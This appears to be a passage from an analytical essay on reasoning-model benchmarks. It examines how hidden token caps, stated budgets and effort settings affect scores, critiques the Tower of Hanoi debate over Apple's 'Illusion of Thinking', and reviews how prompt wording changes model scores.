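One possible explanation is ordinary variation between calls, since a model can produce different text for the same prompt even without deliberate randomness. Another is differences between hosts, since LLaMA-3 8B, which accounts for 712 of the 1,193 pairs, ran at three companies (Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova). A host's software can affect scores substantially, and Verma cites a survey in which changing only the software that ran a model moved its GSM8K score by up to 16.6 points. But hosting can't be the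 whole explanation, because LLaMA-3.3 70B ran at a single company and still produced 297 pairs, while Qwen ran at two and produced 78.

Random variation should turn wrong answers right about as often as it turns right answers wrong, and the scores fit that pattern. According to the paper, most of the drops occur at limits of 1,024 tokens or more. But when the limit increased from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, LLaMA-3 8B's score on GSM8K fell only from 68.7% to 67.0%, within its margin of error, and the other three models' scores rose slightly or substantially.

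The number of pairs also overstates how many questions were affected, because a question that a model gets right at 512 tokens and wrong at 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 counts as three pairs. The paper concludes that overthinking is specific to each model because different models rarely fail on the same questions. But independent random changes would also rarely fall on the same questions.

Running every question twice at the same cap would test whether changing the cap turns right answers wrong. If right answers turned wrong about as often between those two runs as they did between caps, the cap would not be the cause. The study made only one call per combination, so its data can't show this. The reversal on GSM8K holds despite the doubt about overthinking, because changes of a point or two can't explain a 14-point lead.

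### Hidden caps, stated budgets and effort settings

Papers often use "budget" for several controls that work differently. A model may well think for too long when something leads it to think longer, but a token limit the model can't see can't lead it to think longer.

| Control | What reaches the model | What happens to the response |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | Nothing | The software cuts the text at the limit |
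| Stated budget | A length limit in the prompt | The model may write more or less, with no guarantee |
| Effort setting | Depends on the provider | The model thinks more or less, by an amount that varies with the question |
| Forced end of thinking | A marker that closes the thinking phase | The model has to answer from the reasoning it has |

Verma prompted two Qwen3 models to keep their thinking on GSM8K problems under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens and tested how well they complied.

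| Model | Stated budget | Mean thinking tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B exceeded a stated budget of 256 tokens on 82.5% of the problems but usually stopped well short of a budget of 1,024. Verma concludes that a stated budget is only advice, which is right in that it doesn't enforce a limit. But quadrupling the budget still raised the model's average thinking length by 70%, and the shorter responses were no less accurate.

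The same token limit can therefore produce very different scores. Qwen3-8B scored 92.0% with a stated budget of 256 tokens, but 8.4% when Verma left thinking on and imposed a hidden cap of 256. A paper that reports "a budget of 256 tokens" without specifying whether it was stated or hidden omits most of what readers need to interpret the score.

Models may also use only a small part of a high limit. In *ReasonLab* (2026), raising the thinking budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved scores by 0.48 to 2.10 points across four model families. At the medium setting of 8,192 tokens, the models averaged 590 to 1,611 thinking tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the limit. A higher limit probably made no difference for most questions.

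Effort settings are harder to compare across providers. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that settings with the same name work through different mechanisms, which providers sometimes only partly disclose. According to *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business data tasks, Kimi K3 treats "medium" as "high", and GLM 5.3 Flash treats both "low" and "medium" as "high". Running every model at "medium" can therefore mean running some of them at "high".

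### Answers from partial reasoning

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven current reasoning models answer from unfinished reasoning on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They let each model reason with a limit of at least 32,000 tokens and saved the text. Then they cut it at various lengths and asked the same model to answer at once. If a response had already finished by the cut, they kept its original answer.

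The average score was 53.4% with no reasoning, 65.5% with up to 500 tokens of it, 71.7% with 1,500 and 75.0% with 4,000. The full runs averaged 76.9%. Most of the benefit came early, but not on every benchmark. Cutting the reasoning off at 1,500 tokens lowered the average from 95.1% to 94.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but from 88.3% to 72.9% on GPQA-Diamond.

How unfinished responses are handled can also separate otherwise tied models. Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro are practically equal in the full runs, but on average across the benchmarks, DeepSeek finished about 76% of its responses within 1,500 thinking tokens and Qwen only 47%.

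| Treatment of long responses | Qwen3.7 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Let them finish | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| Cut at 1,500 tokens and ask for an answer | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| Cut at 1,500 tokens and count as wrong | At most about 47% | At least about 55% |

The last row is calculated from figures that Wang and colleagues report; they didn't run this test. If truncated responses count as wrong, Qwen's score can't exceed the percentage of questions it finishes. DeepSeek, which doesn't finish 24% of questions, would fall from 79 points to no lower than 55. DeepSeek would therefore lead by at least eight points, although the two models are tied when they can finish. Asking for an answer reduces the gap to 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, since a rough calculation that treats the two scores as independent gives a margin of ±2.7.

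How the tester asks for the answer may matter too. GPT-OSS 120B's score fell the most with the cut at 1,500 tokens, from 70.0% to 59.9%. For this model and GLM-5.3 Flash, the harness closed the thinking phase and made the model continue directly after "Answer:". The other five models received a new request that quoted their partial reasoning. A comparison between the two groups therefore reflects both the models' abilities and the method used.

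Wang and colleagues also gave the last 1,000 or so tokens of the partial reasoning to Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing anything. At the 1,500-token cut, this raised the average from 71.7% to 75.8%. The partial reasoning may contain more than the original model could use when forced to answer, but Jev also knows a lot, since it scored 68.0% from the questions alone.

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Broken Chains* that partial reasoning can be worse than none. They measured how many tokens GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 normally used on AIME problems, then allowed them between 10% and 70% of that. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek scored 17% when it reasoned as usual and 53% when the prompt told it to answer directly. With a tenth of its usual tokens, Gemini scored 17% with reasoning and 67% without. They suggest that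 an unfinished chain of reasoning misleads the model.

A simpler explanation is that many of the responses contained no answer. The paper describes a token limit, but no step that asks the model to answer once it reaches the limit. Without that step, a model that reasons first is more likely to be cut off before it answers than one that answers directly. The comparison would then show how much truncation lowers scores, but not whether partial reasoning misleads the model. Wang and colleagues did ask for an answer, and found that 500 tokens of reasoning raised the average score by 12 points compared with no reasoning.

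The exception was Grok 4.1, which still scored 83% with 10% of its usual tokens, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek scored zero. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that Grok performs unusually well under token limits. But Akimitsu found that the token cap didn't count the hidden thinking of another Grok model. If the same was true of Grok 4.1, it could keep thinking after its rivals had to stop, which would explain its lead.

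Forcing every model to stop thinking at the same length also favors some models over others. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) ended the thinking phase at points from 0 to 28,000 tokens, within a total limit of 32,000. Most models improved sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off, but the best length differed by model and task. Some models did worse on some tasks with any additional reasoning. Because the models actually reasoned for longer in these tests, the declines are better evidence of overthinking than the right-to-wrong pairs under a hidden cap.

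### Frontier models at different effort settings

In some tests of recent models, changing the effort setting changes much of the ranking. Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026), in *Chartography*, asked models 100 questions about charts from professional work, such as survival curves and wind maps. Each question was a single zero-shot call without tools, repeated 20 times. Twelve models ran at both their default effort and a higher setting. These are the eight that ranked highest at the default:

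| Model | Default (rank of 12) | Higher effort (rank of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5% (1) | 45.0% (1) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.5% (2) | 34.8% (2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% (3) | 31.0% (5) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 26.6% (4) | 34.0% (3) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.6% (5) | 24.4% (7) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.4% (6) | 31.4% (4) |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.3% (7) | 16.7% (8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (8) | 29.6% (6) |

The first two places don't change, but the order below them does. Muse Spark leads Luna by 2.2 points at the default effort and trails it by 7.0 at higher effort. GPT-5.4 more than doubles its score and passes both Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark. The paper's confidence intervals, about one point either way, are too narrow to account for the choice of charts. They appear to show how much the scores would vary if the models answered the same 100 questions again. The changes in order are therefore fairly certain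 for these charts but less certain for others.

The table also shows that a leaderboard that mixes settings can hide a gap between models. GPT-5.4 scores 29.6% at higher effort, about the same as Claude Fable 5 at its default (29.5%). With both at the default, GPT-5.4 is 15.4 points behind.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found the same ranking of seven models at low, medium and high effort, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in the first three places. The models had to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, across 4,861 items. More effort could change little at the top, since GPT-5.5 scored 95.0% at low effort and 95.6% at the highest setting. The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, gained 7.3 points between low and high effort but started almost 13 points behind the next model.

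Higher effort can widen the gap between two models without changing their order. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The paper suggests that models may notice more details at high effort but misread them. Each model's initial output limit was the same at both settings, so truncation could also have contributed, though the scores include a step for completing unfinished answers.

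The effect of reasoning effort depends on the questions as well as the model. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna at four effort settings. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 64.9% with no reasoning effort, 85.1% at low, and 88.1% at both medium and high, although high used two-thirds more tokens than medium. On MedXpertQA, a harder medical test, it scored 53.4% at low effort and 53.0% at high. Testing Luna at low effort would therefore put it at a disadvantage on GPQA-Diamond but not on MedXpertQA.

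Agents take many steps and use tools, so their results are less direct evidence about single calls, but they also show that more effort doesn't always help. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), OpenAI's Astra typically ran 4.8 times as long at maximum effort as at medium, with no detectable difference in its score on 100 prediction tasks. In *Argo-Bench*, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, but Qwen 3.8 Max scored 26.3 at medium effort and 24.4 at high.

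Qwen's drop may come from a length limit. Its context window, the total amount of text it can handle at once, is shorter than those of the other models in *Argo-Bench*, and all 65 runs that filled the window were Qwen's. Longer thinking fills the window sooner. A single call can also run out of room when a tester raises the effort setting without raising the token cap, so the truncation rate needs checking again at each effort level.

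## Did reasoning models fail the Tower of Hanoi, or run out of room?

In June 2025, a team at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on logic puzzles once the puzzles are large enough. Critics replied that the token limit was too low for the solutions, so the test couldn't show whether the models could reason. Which side is right depends on the size of the puzzle. The models failed the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle at the centre of the dispute, at seven to nine disks, where a full solution takes less than a tenth of the limit. With 13 or more disks, a full solution doesn't fit within the limit, so no model could have passed.

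### Four puzzles and a complete list of moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with N disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must move the other N − 1 disks to the middle peg, then move them again later to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2^N − 1, or 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

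In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles because a tester can make them bigger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where scores collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks to another peg | 2^N − 1 moves | 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one free square | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
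| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N stacked blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in proportion to N | 30 blocks |

The prompt contained the rules, a small solved example to show the format, and an instruction to list every move. Because of the example, the test was not strictly zero-shot. A program then simulated the listed moves in order. A response failed if it contained an illegal move, but a legal solution counted as correct even if it took more moves than the minimum.

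The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, all capped at 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues report 25 responses per model and puzzle size, after filtering out those that didn't follow the requested format. They don't say how many they removed. R1 scored 18.2% at eight disks, which is impossible with 25 responses but would fit 4 out of 22, so the number of responses apparently varied.

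R1's score fell from 18.2% at eight disks to about zero at nine. Claude with thinking solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but scored close to zero at eight disks. Both models' scores collapsed, though at a higher number of disks than the scores of the same companies' non-thinking models.

The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew. More surprisingly, they began to use fewer near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has a fundamental scaling limit.

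### Where a full list stops fitting

To find out whether the cap caused the collapse, we need to know how many tokens each move takes. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, put it at 10 after checking with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated 8.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 8 per move | Tokens at 10 per move | Share of the 64,000 cap (at 10) |
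|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,016 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 4,088 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 81,910 | 128% |

On either estimate, the token limit leaves room to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Khan and colleagues are right that failure around 13 disks was mathematically inevitable, but wrong that this matches the failures in the Apple study, because R1 had already collapsed at nine disks, where the list is one-sixteenth as long as it is for 13.

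Khan and colleagues estimate from the Apple team's charts that models use another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens to think through moderately hard puzzles. Even after 20,000 tokens of thinking, the list of moves for 12 disks would fit, with about 3,000 tokens left.

The prompt could make the thinking longer than that, because it instructed the models to write out the complete list of moves for any solution they explored while thinking. But with eight disks, 25 complete copies of the list would fit within the cap.

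The cap would explain a collapse at seven disks only if the models rewrote the whole list after every move. A puzzle with M moves would then take about 10 × M(M + 1)/2 tokens, or 20,160 for six disks and 81,280 for seven. Lawsen's first version assumed something like this and said the experiments "systematically" exceeded the models' output limits. Commenters pointed out that models don't write this way. The second version said only that the experiments "risk exceeding" the limits, and acknowledged that most models collapsed well before reaching them.

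The critics were right about the largest puzzles. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed every Tower of Hanoi result above 12 disks.

### Did the models stop on purpose?

In the second version, Lawsen argues that the models chose to cut their answers short. The evidence is a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model stopped listing moves and wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". On this view, a model may be able to continue but fail because the scoring program requires every move.

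If the token cap or early stopping caused the collapse, most failed lists should be correct up to the point where they stop. Shojaee and colleagues instead report wrong moves early in the lists. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 to 50 of 255, after only 400 to 500 tokens of the list. With ten disks, it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves. This is good evidence against either explanation as the main cause. It would be stronger if the paper gave the number of failed lists that contained no illegal move. The format filter may also have removed some abbreviated answers.

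Lawsen's comment also needs some caution because Claude Opus wrote most of the text, and the news site The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Its strongest point, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, still holds. Under the rules, a boat for three people can't take more than five pairs across, but the Apple team tested puzzles with six or more pairs and marked every response to them wrong.

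The revised paper leaves out those puzzles, although it describes the problem as a change in the "puzzle dynamics" and doesn't call the puzzles impossible. The collapse doesn't depend on them, because most models had already failed at three pairs.

Results on solvable river crossings show that solution length is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, with ten attempts at each. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves solve the puzzle.

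### Replications with tokens to spare

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with up to eight disks and a cap of 30,000 tokens, about 12 times what the longest list of moves needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models still collapsed, and truncation can't have been the cause because no response hit the cap. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which each model fails is uncertain.

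Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the need for a long answer by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the success rate still dropped sharply from about eight disks. They take this as evidence that the limit is partly cognitive. The result shows that the length of a single answer wasn't the only obstacle, but the model still had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right across the requests, so small errors could add up.

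A cap can't directly explain the shortened thinking, since the models don't see the cap. Lawsen suggests that models misjudge how much they can write and give up early. But in the split-up test, Gemini also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard for it, even though each answer was short. So the prospect of a long answer probably isn't the whole explanation. The averages may be misleading, though, because when an attempt fails on the first request, only the opening moves count toward the average, and those may need less thought than later ones.

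### Can small errors explain the collapse?

Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and one wrong token ruins the answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all T tokens right is p^T. With p = 0.9999, a 10,000-token answer is right 37% of the time. With p = 0.999, it is right less than 0.005% of the time.

Counting moves is more realistic than counting tokens, because most of the tokens in a move are brackets, commas and spaces that a model rarely gets wrong. The same formula then gives these chances of solving the whole puzzle:

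| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model with a 90% success rate at one size would have a rate of about 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. A score can therefore collapse within a few disks even if the model is just as reliable on each move.

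In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found abrupt declines, often of more than 50 points. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt drop is a sign of pattern matching. But the p^T formula, which they also use for the Tower of Hanoi, predicts an abrupt drop even for a model that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate.

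The formula's assumptions may not hold. It assumes that the model can't correct an error, although a reasoning model can check its work before writing the final list. It counts any wrong move as a failure, but the Apple team's scorer accepted solutions with extra moves, so a model could recover from a legal but unhelpful move. It also assumes that every move is equally hard and that one error doesn't make the next more likely.

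The Apple team's own results don't fit a constant error rate. A first error around move 45 with eight disks suggests that Claude gets roughly 97.8% of moves right. At that rate, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but it solved it almost every time. Its error rate per move must therefore have risen with the number of disks, so accumulating errors explain only part of the collapse.

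Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random errors by running R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that randomness wasn't the cause, but it doesn't test whether errors accumulate, because a model with no randomness can still make a mistake somewhere in the 255 moves that eight disks require. Each size also has only one puzzle, so repeated runs at temperature zero should give nearly the same response and add little evidence.

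### One move per call

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) measured the error rate at each step. They gave the models a correct strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, then compared a single long response with a separate call for every move. Each separate call showed the model only the current position. The separate calls generally worked better.

In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and spread fairly evenly across the steps. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each step wrong in at most 8% of attempts. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost always right, but a few went wrong more than half the time. At those steps, the models usually chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when they wrote down the new position.

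This affects the usual remedy of asking several times and taking a vote. If a model gets a step wrong 8% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority of three answers is wrong less than 2% of the time. If it gets a step wrong 60% of the time and repeats the same mistake, the vote is wrong 65% of the time. Voting therefore suits the Tower of Hanoi. Pushkin and Abbé describe how Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk version, which takes about a million moves, by combining separate calls with voting. On Checker Jumping, o4-mini's score with voting fell from 76% with 11 checkers of each colour to 16% with 12.

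The difficulty of a step also depends on where the model starts. GPT-5.2 got one Checker Jumping step right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier, so no single value of p can describe that step.

Pushkin and Abbé used this to improve on voting. When the answers for a step disagree, their method has the model predict several moves ahead from nearby positions and combines the results. With this method, o4-mini scored 76% on the 195-move puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, using about 7 million tokens per solution.

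Separate calls don't always help. Su, Marques and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote all the moves at once, because they got stuck in loops. Unlike Pushkin and Abbé, the researchers showed the models all their earlier moves and gave them no strategy, and either difference could explain the worse result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns, the pair struggled with four or more disks and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

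The newest models in these puzzle studies date from late 2025, so the studies don't show how many disks a model like GPT-6 Astra can manage. Long tasks in general are still hard. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of 77 tasks (41.6%) at a very high effort setting. Those tasks require many different decisions over a long sequence of steps, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably a model can repeat a simple procedure.

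### Writing a program or carrying out its steps

Lawsen also changed the task, asking for a short Lua program that prints the moves for 15 disks instead of the moves themselves, which would take about 330,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says the budget didn't allow enough trials for a strong statistical test. Of these models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in the Apple study.

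The result shows that the models can write the solution method, a standard programming exercise. It doesn't test whether they can carry out the steps, because the same few lines of code solve the puzzle with three disks or 15.

The Apple team had run the opposite test, putting the algorithm in the prompt so that the models only had to follow it. The models still collapsed at about the same number of disks. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models struggled to carry out the steps, and Khan and colleagues read it the same way. The matching result for Checker Jumping is weaker evidence. The algorithm in that prompt tries possible moves and backs up when they fail, so a model following it still has to search for the solution.

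Both sides therefore agree that the models know the method but can't reliably execute it for hundreds of moves in plain text. They disagree about whether that counts as a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether they understand. Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a model without the tools that even ordinary chatbots have.

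Khan and colleagues tried such tools on River Crossing. Without them, o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. When it could run Python code, it solved 20 pairs with a four-person boat, after simulating its first plan and finding a mistake. GPT-4o had the same tool but returned an invalid solution. These are case studies rather than success rates. They also don't show that the larger puzzle requires tools, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 100 pairs with a four-person boat without them.

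### Separating the test's limits from the model's

Much of the dispute would have been unnecessary if the Apple team had sorted the failed responses at each puzzle size by whether they hit the token cap, stopped early after only legal moves, or contained an illegal move. If a response hit the cap, the tester can rerun the puzzle with a higher one. If the model stopped early, the tester can ask it to continue and see whether the next moves are right. An illegal move, which some responses contained, is the model's own error whatever the cap. A simple search program can also check beforehand that every puzzle has a solution.

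Starting the model partway through a puzzle separates the two limits more directly, because the puzzle stays just as large while the answer becomes short. Pushkin and Abbé's one-move test does this for o4-mini, which was right at least 92% of the time at every step of the 12-disk puzzle. But even a model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would have less than a 2% chance of completing all 4,095 moves without an error. A model that nearly always gets the next move right can therefore score zero on the 12-disk puzzle, even when the whole list of moves fits under the cap.

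## How much does the wording of the prompt change a reasoning model's score?

Rewording a prompt without changing the task could move an early language model's score by tens of points, but in most tests of reasoning models it moves the score by a few points at most. But the evidence on reasoning models is weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from questions the models nearly always get right or from tests too small to detect a five-point difference.

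### The early studies, 2022 to 2024

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, this raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K it raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%. They then tried 15 other sentences on MultiArith. These are some of the results:

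| Sentence after the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| (no sentence) | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The model scored at least 45.7% with each of the nine sentences that encouraged reasoning, and at most 18.8% with each of the other seven. So most of the effect came from whether the model wrote out its steps. The exact words still mattered, since scores for the nine sentences differed by up to 33 points. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a review of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that writing out steps helps mainly with maths and logic.

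In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt's layout, such as the spacing, the capital letters, and whether a colon or a line break followed "Answer". They ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt, and compared the scores from the best and worst of ten random layouts. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had gaps of up to 56 points.

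Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under another. In most of these experiments the models wrote no reasoning, and the harness checked which of the allowed answers the model gave the highest probability.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested how paraphrasing the instructions changes a model's score. They had GPT-3.5 reword the instructions for 25 tasks, removed the faulty versions by hand, and kept about 200 per task. The full study added 14 tasks and some human-written paraphrases, and covered 20 models and 6.5 million answers. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, T0pp ranked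 first of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

The T0pp example is an extreme case. Mizrahi and colleagues chose the two paraphrases whose rankings agreed least, out of roughly 15,000 possible pairs, and tested each on only 100 questions, which leaves a margin of error of about ±10 points on a score near 50%. Chance alone would produce some pairs that disagree sharply. But chance doesn't explain the overall result, because the differences were statistically significant for 21 of the 25 tasks.

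More recent models that answer without a thinking phase can still be sensitive to prompt formatting. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". This problem can't arise in a zero-shot prompt, which has no examples to separate.

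### Eight reasoning models on the law school test

Ku tested whether reasoning models are sensitive too, using 1,037 questions from ten past editions of the US law school admission test. Each of the eight models answered every question under three prompts:

- The minimal prompt introduced the question and asked for the answer.
- The expert prompt cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method: identify the premises and conclusion, eliminate each wrong option with a reason, then confirm the choice.
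- The letter-only prompt told the model to reply with one letter and nothing else.

| Model | Minimal | Expert | Letter only | Comparisons equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 |
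| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 |
| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 |

The last two are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning. No model's overall score differed significantly between the prompts. Within question types, the only significant difference was that Gemini did worse on logical reasoning with the expert prompt (p = 0.009). With eight models and two question types, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 13% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the prompt lowered Gemini's score.

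A difference can be non-significant just because the test was too small, so Ku also ran equivalence tests. These start from the assumption that two prompts differ by at least two points and check whether the data rule that out. The nine comparisons per model are apparently the three pairs of prompts, each tested on all the questions and on each of the two question types.

Passing this test means less for a model that makes almost no mistakes. GPT-5 got about 12 of the 1,037 questions wrong with the minimal prompt, so no rewording could have raised its score by more than about 1.2 points, which is within the two-point margin. A bad prompt could have doubled its errors and still stayed within the margin, because two points is about 21 questions.

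The two distilled models' scores had plenty of room to change, but the test had too few questions to show that they stayed within 2 points. When Ku shuffled the answer options, R1 Distill 7B went from right to wrong on 150 questions and from wrong to right on 158. If changing the prompt also changes whether the model is right on about 30% of the questions, the relevant 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores is about ±2.8 points, which is too wide for a ±2 margin even if the two scores are identical. Ku would have needed at least 2,000 questions.

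The results for these two models are still the study's best evidence against large effects. Their scores differed by at most 1.5 points between prompts. Each difference has a 95% margin of error of roughly three points, so the true differences between the three prompts are unlikely to exceed about five points. That is below the median gap of 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues found by changing only the layout, although they compared ten layouts and Ku compared only three prompts.

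Ku's smaller test shows how easily chance can look like sensitivity to wording. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 exam, R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt, 59.7% with the expert prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). On the 1,037 questions, however, its letter-only score was half a point below its score with the minimal prompt.

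All the questions are multiple choice with five options, so the study doesn't cover tasks where a model must work out what form the answer should take. Most of the questions are old enough that the models may have seen them in training, and a model that remembers an answer will give it under any wording. Ku found that most models scored about the same on the April 2025 exam, which none of the models could have seen, so memory probably isn't the main reason for the stable scores.

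### Tests with more room to move

A better test would use questions that reasoning models get right between 30% and 80% of the time. Few studies have done this with enough questions. In Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the scores were in this range, but the test was too small to show whether the prompts led to different scores.

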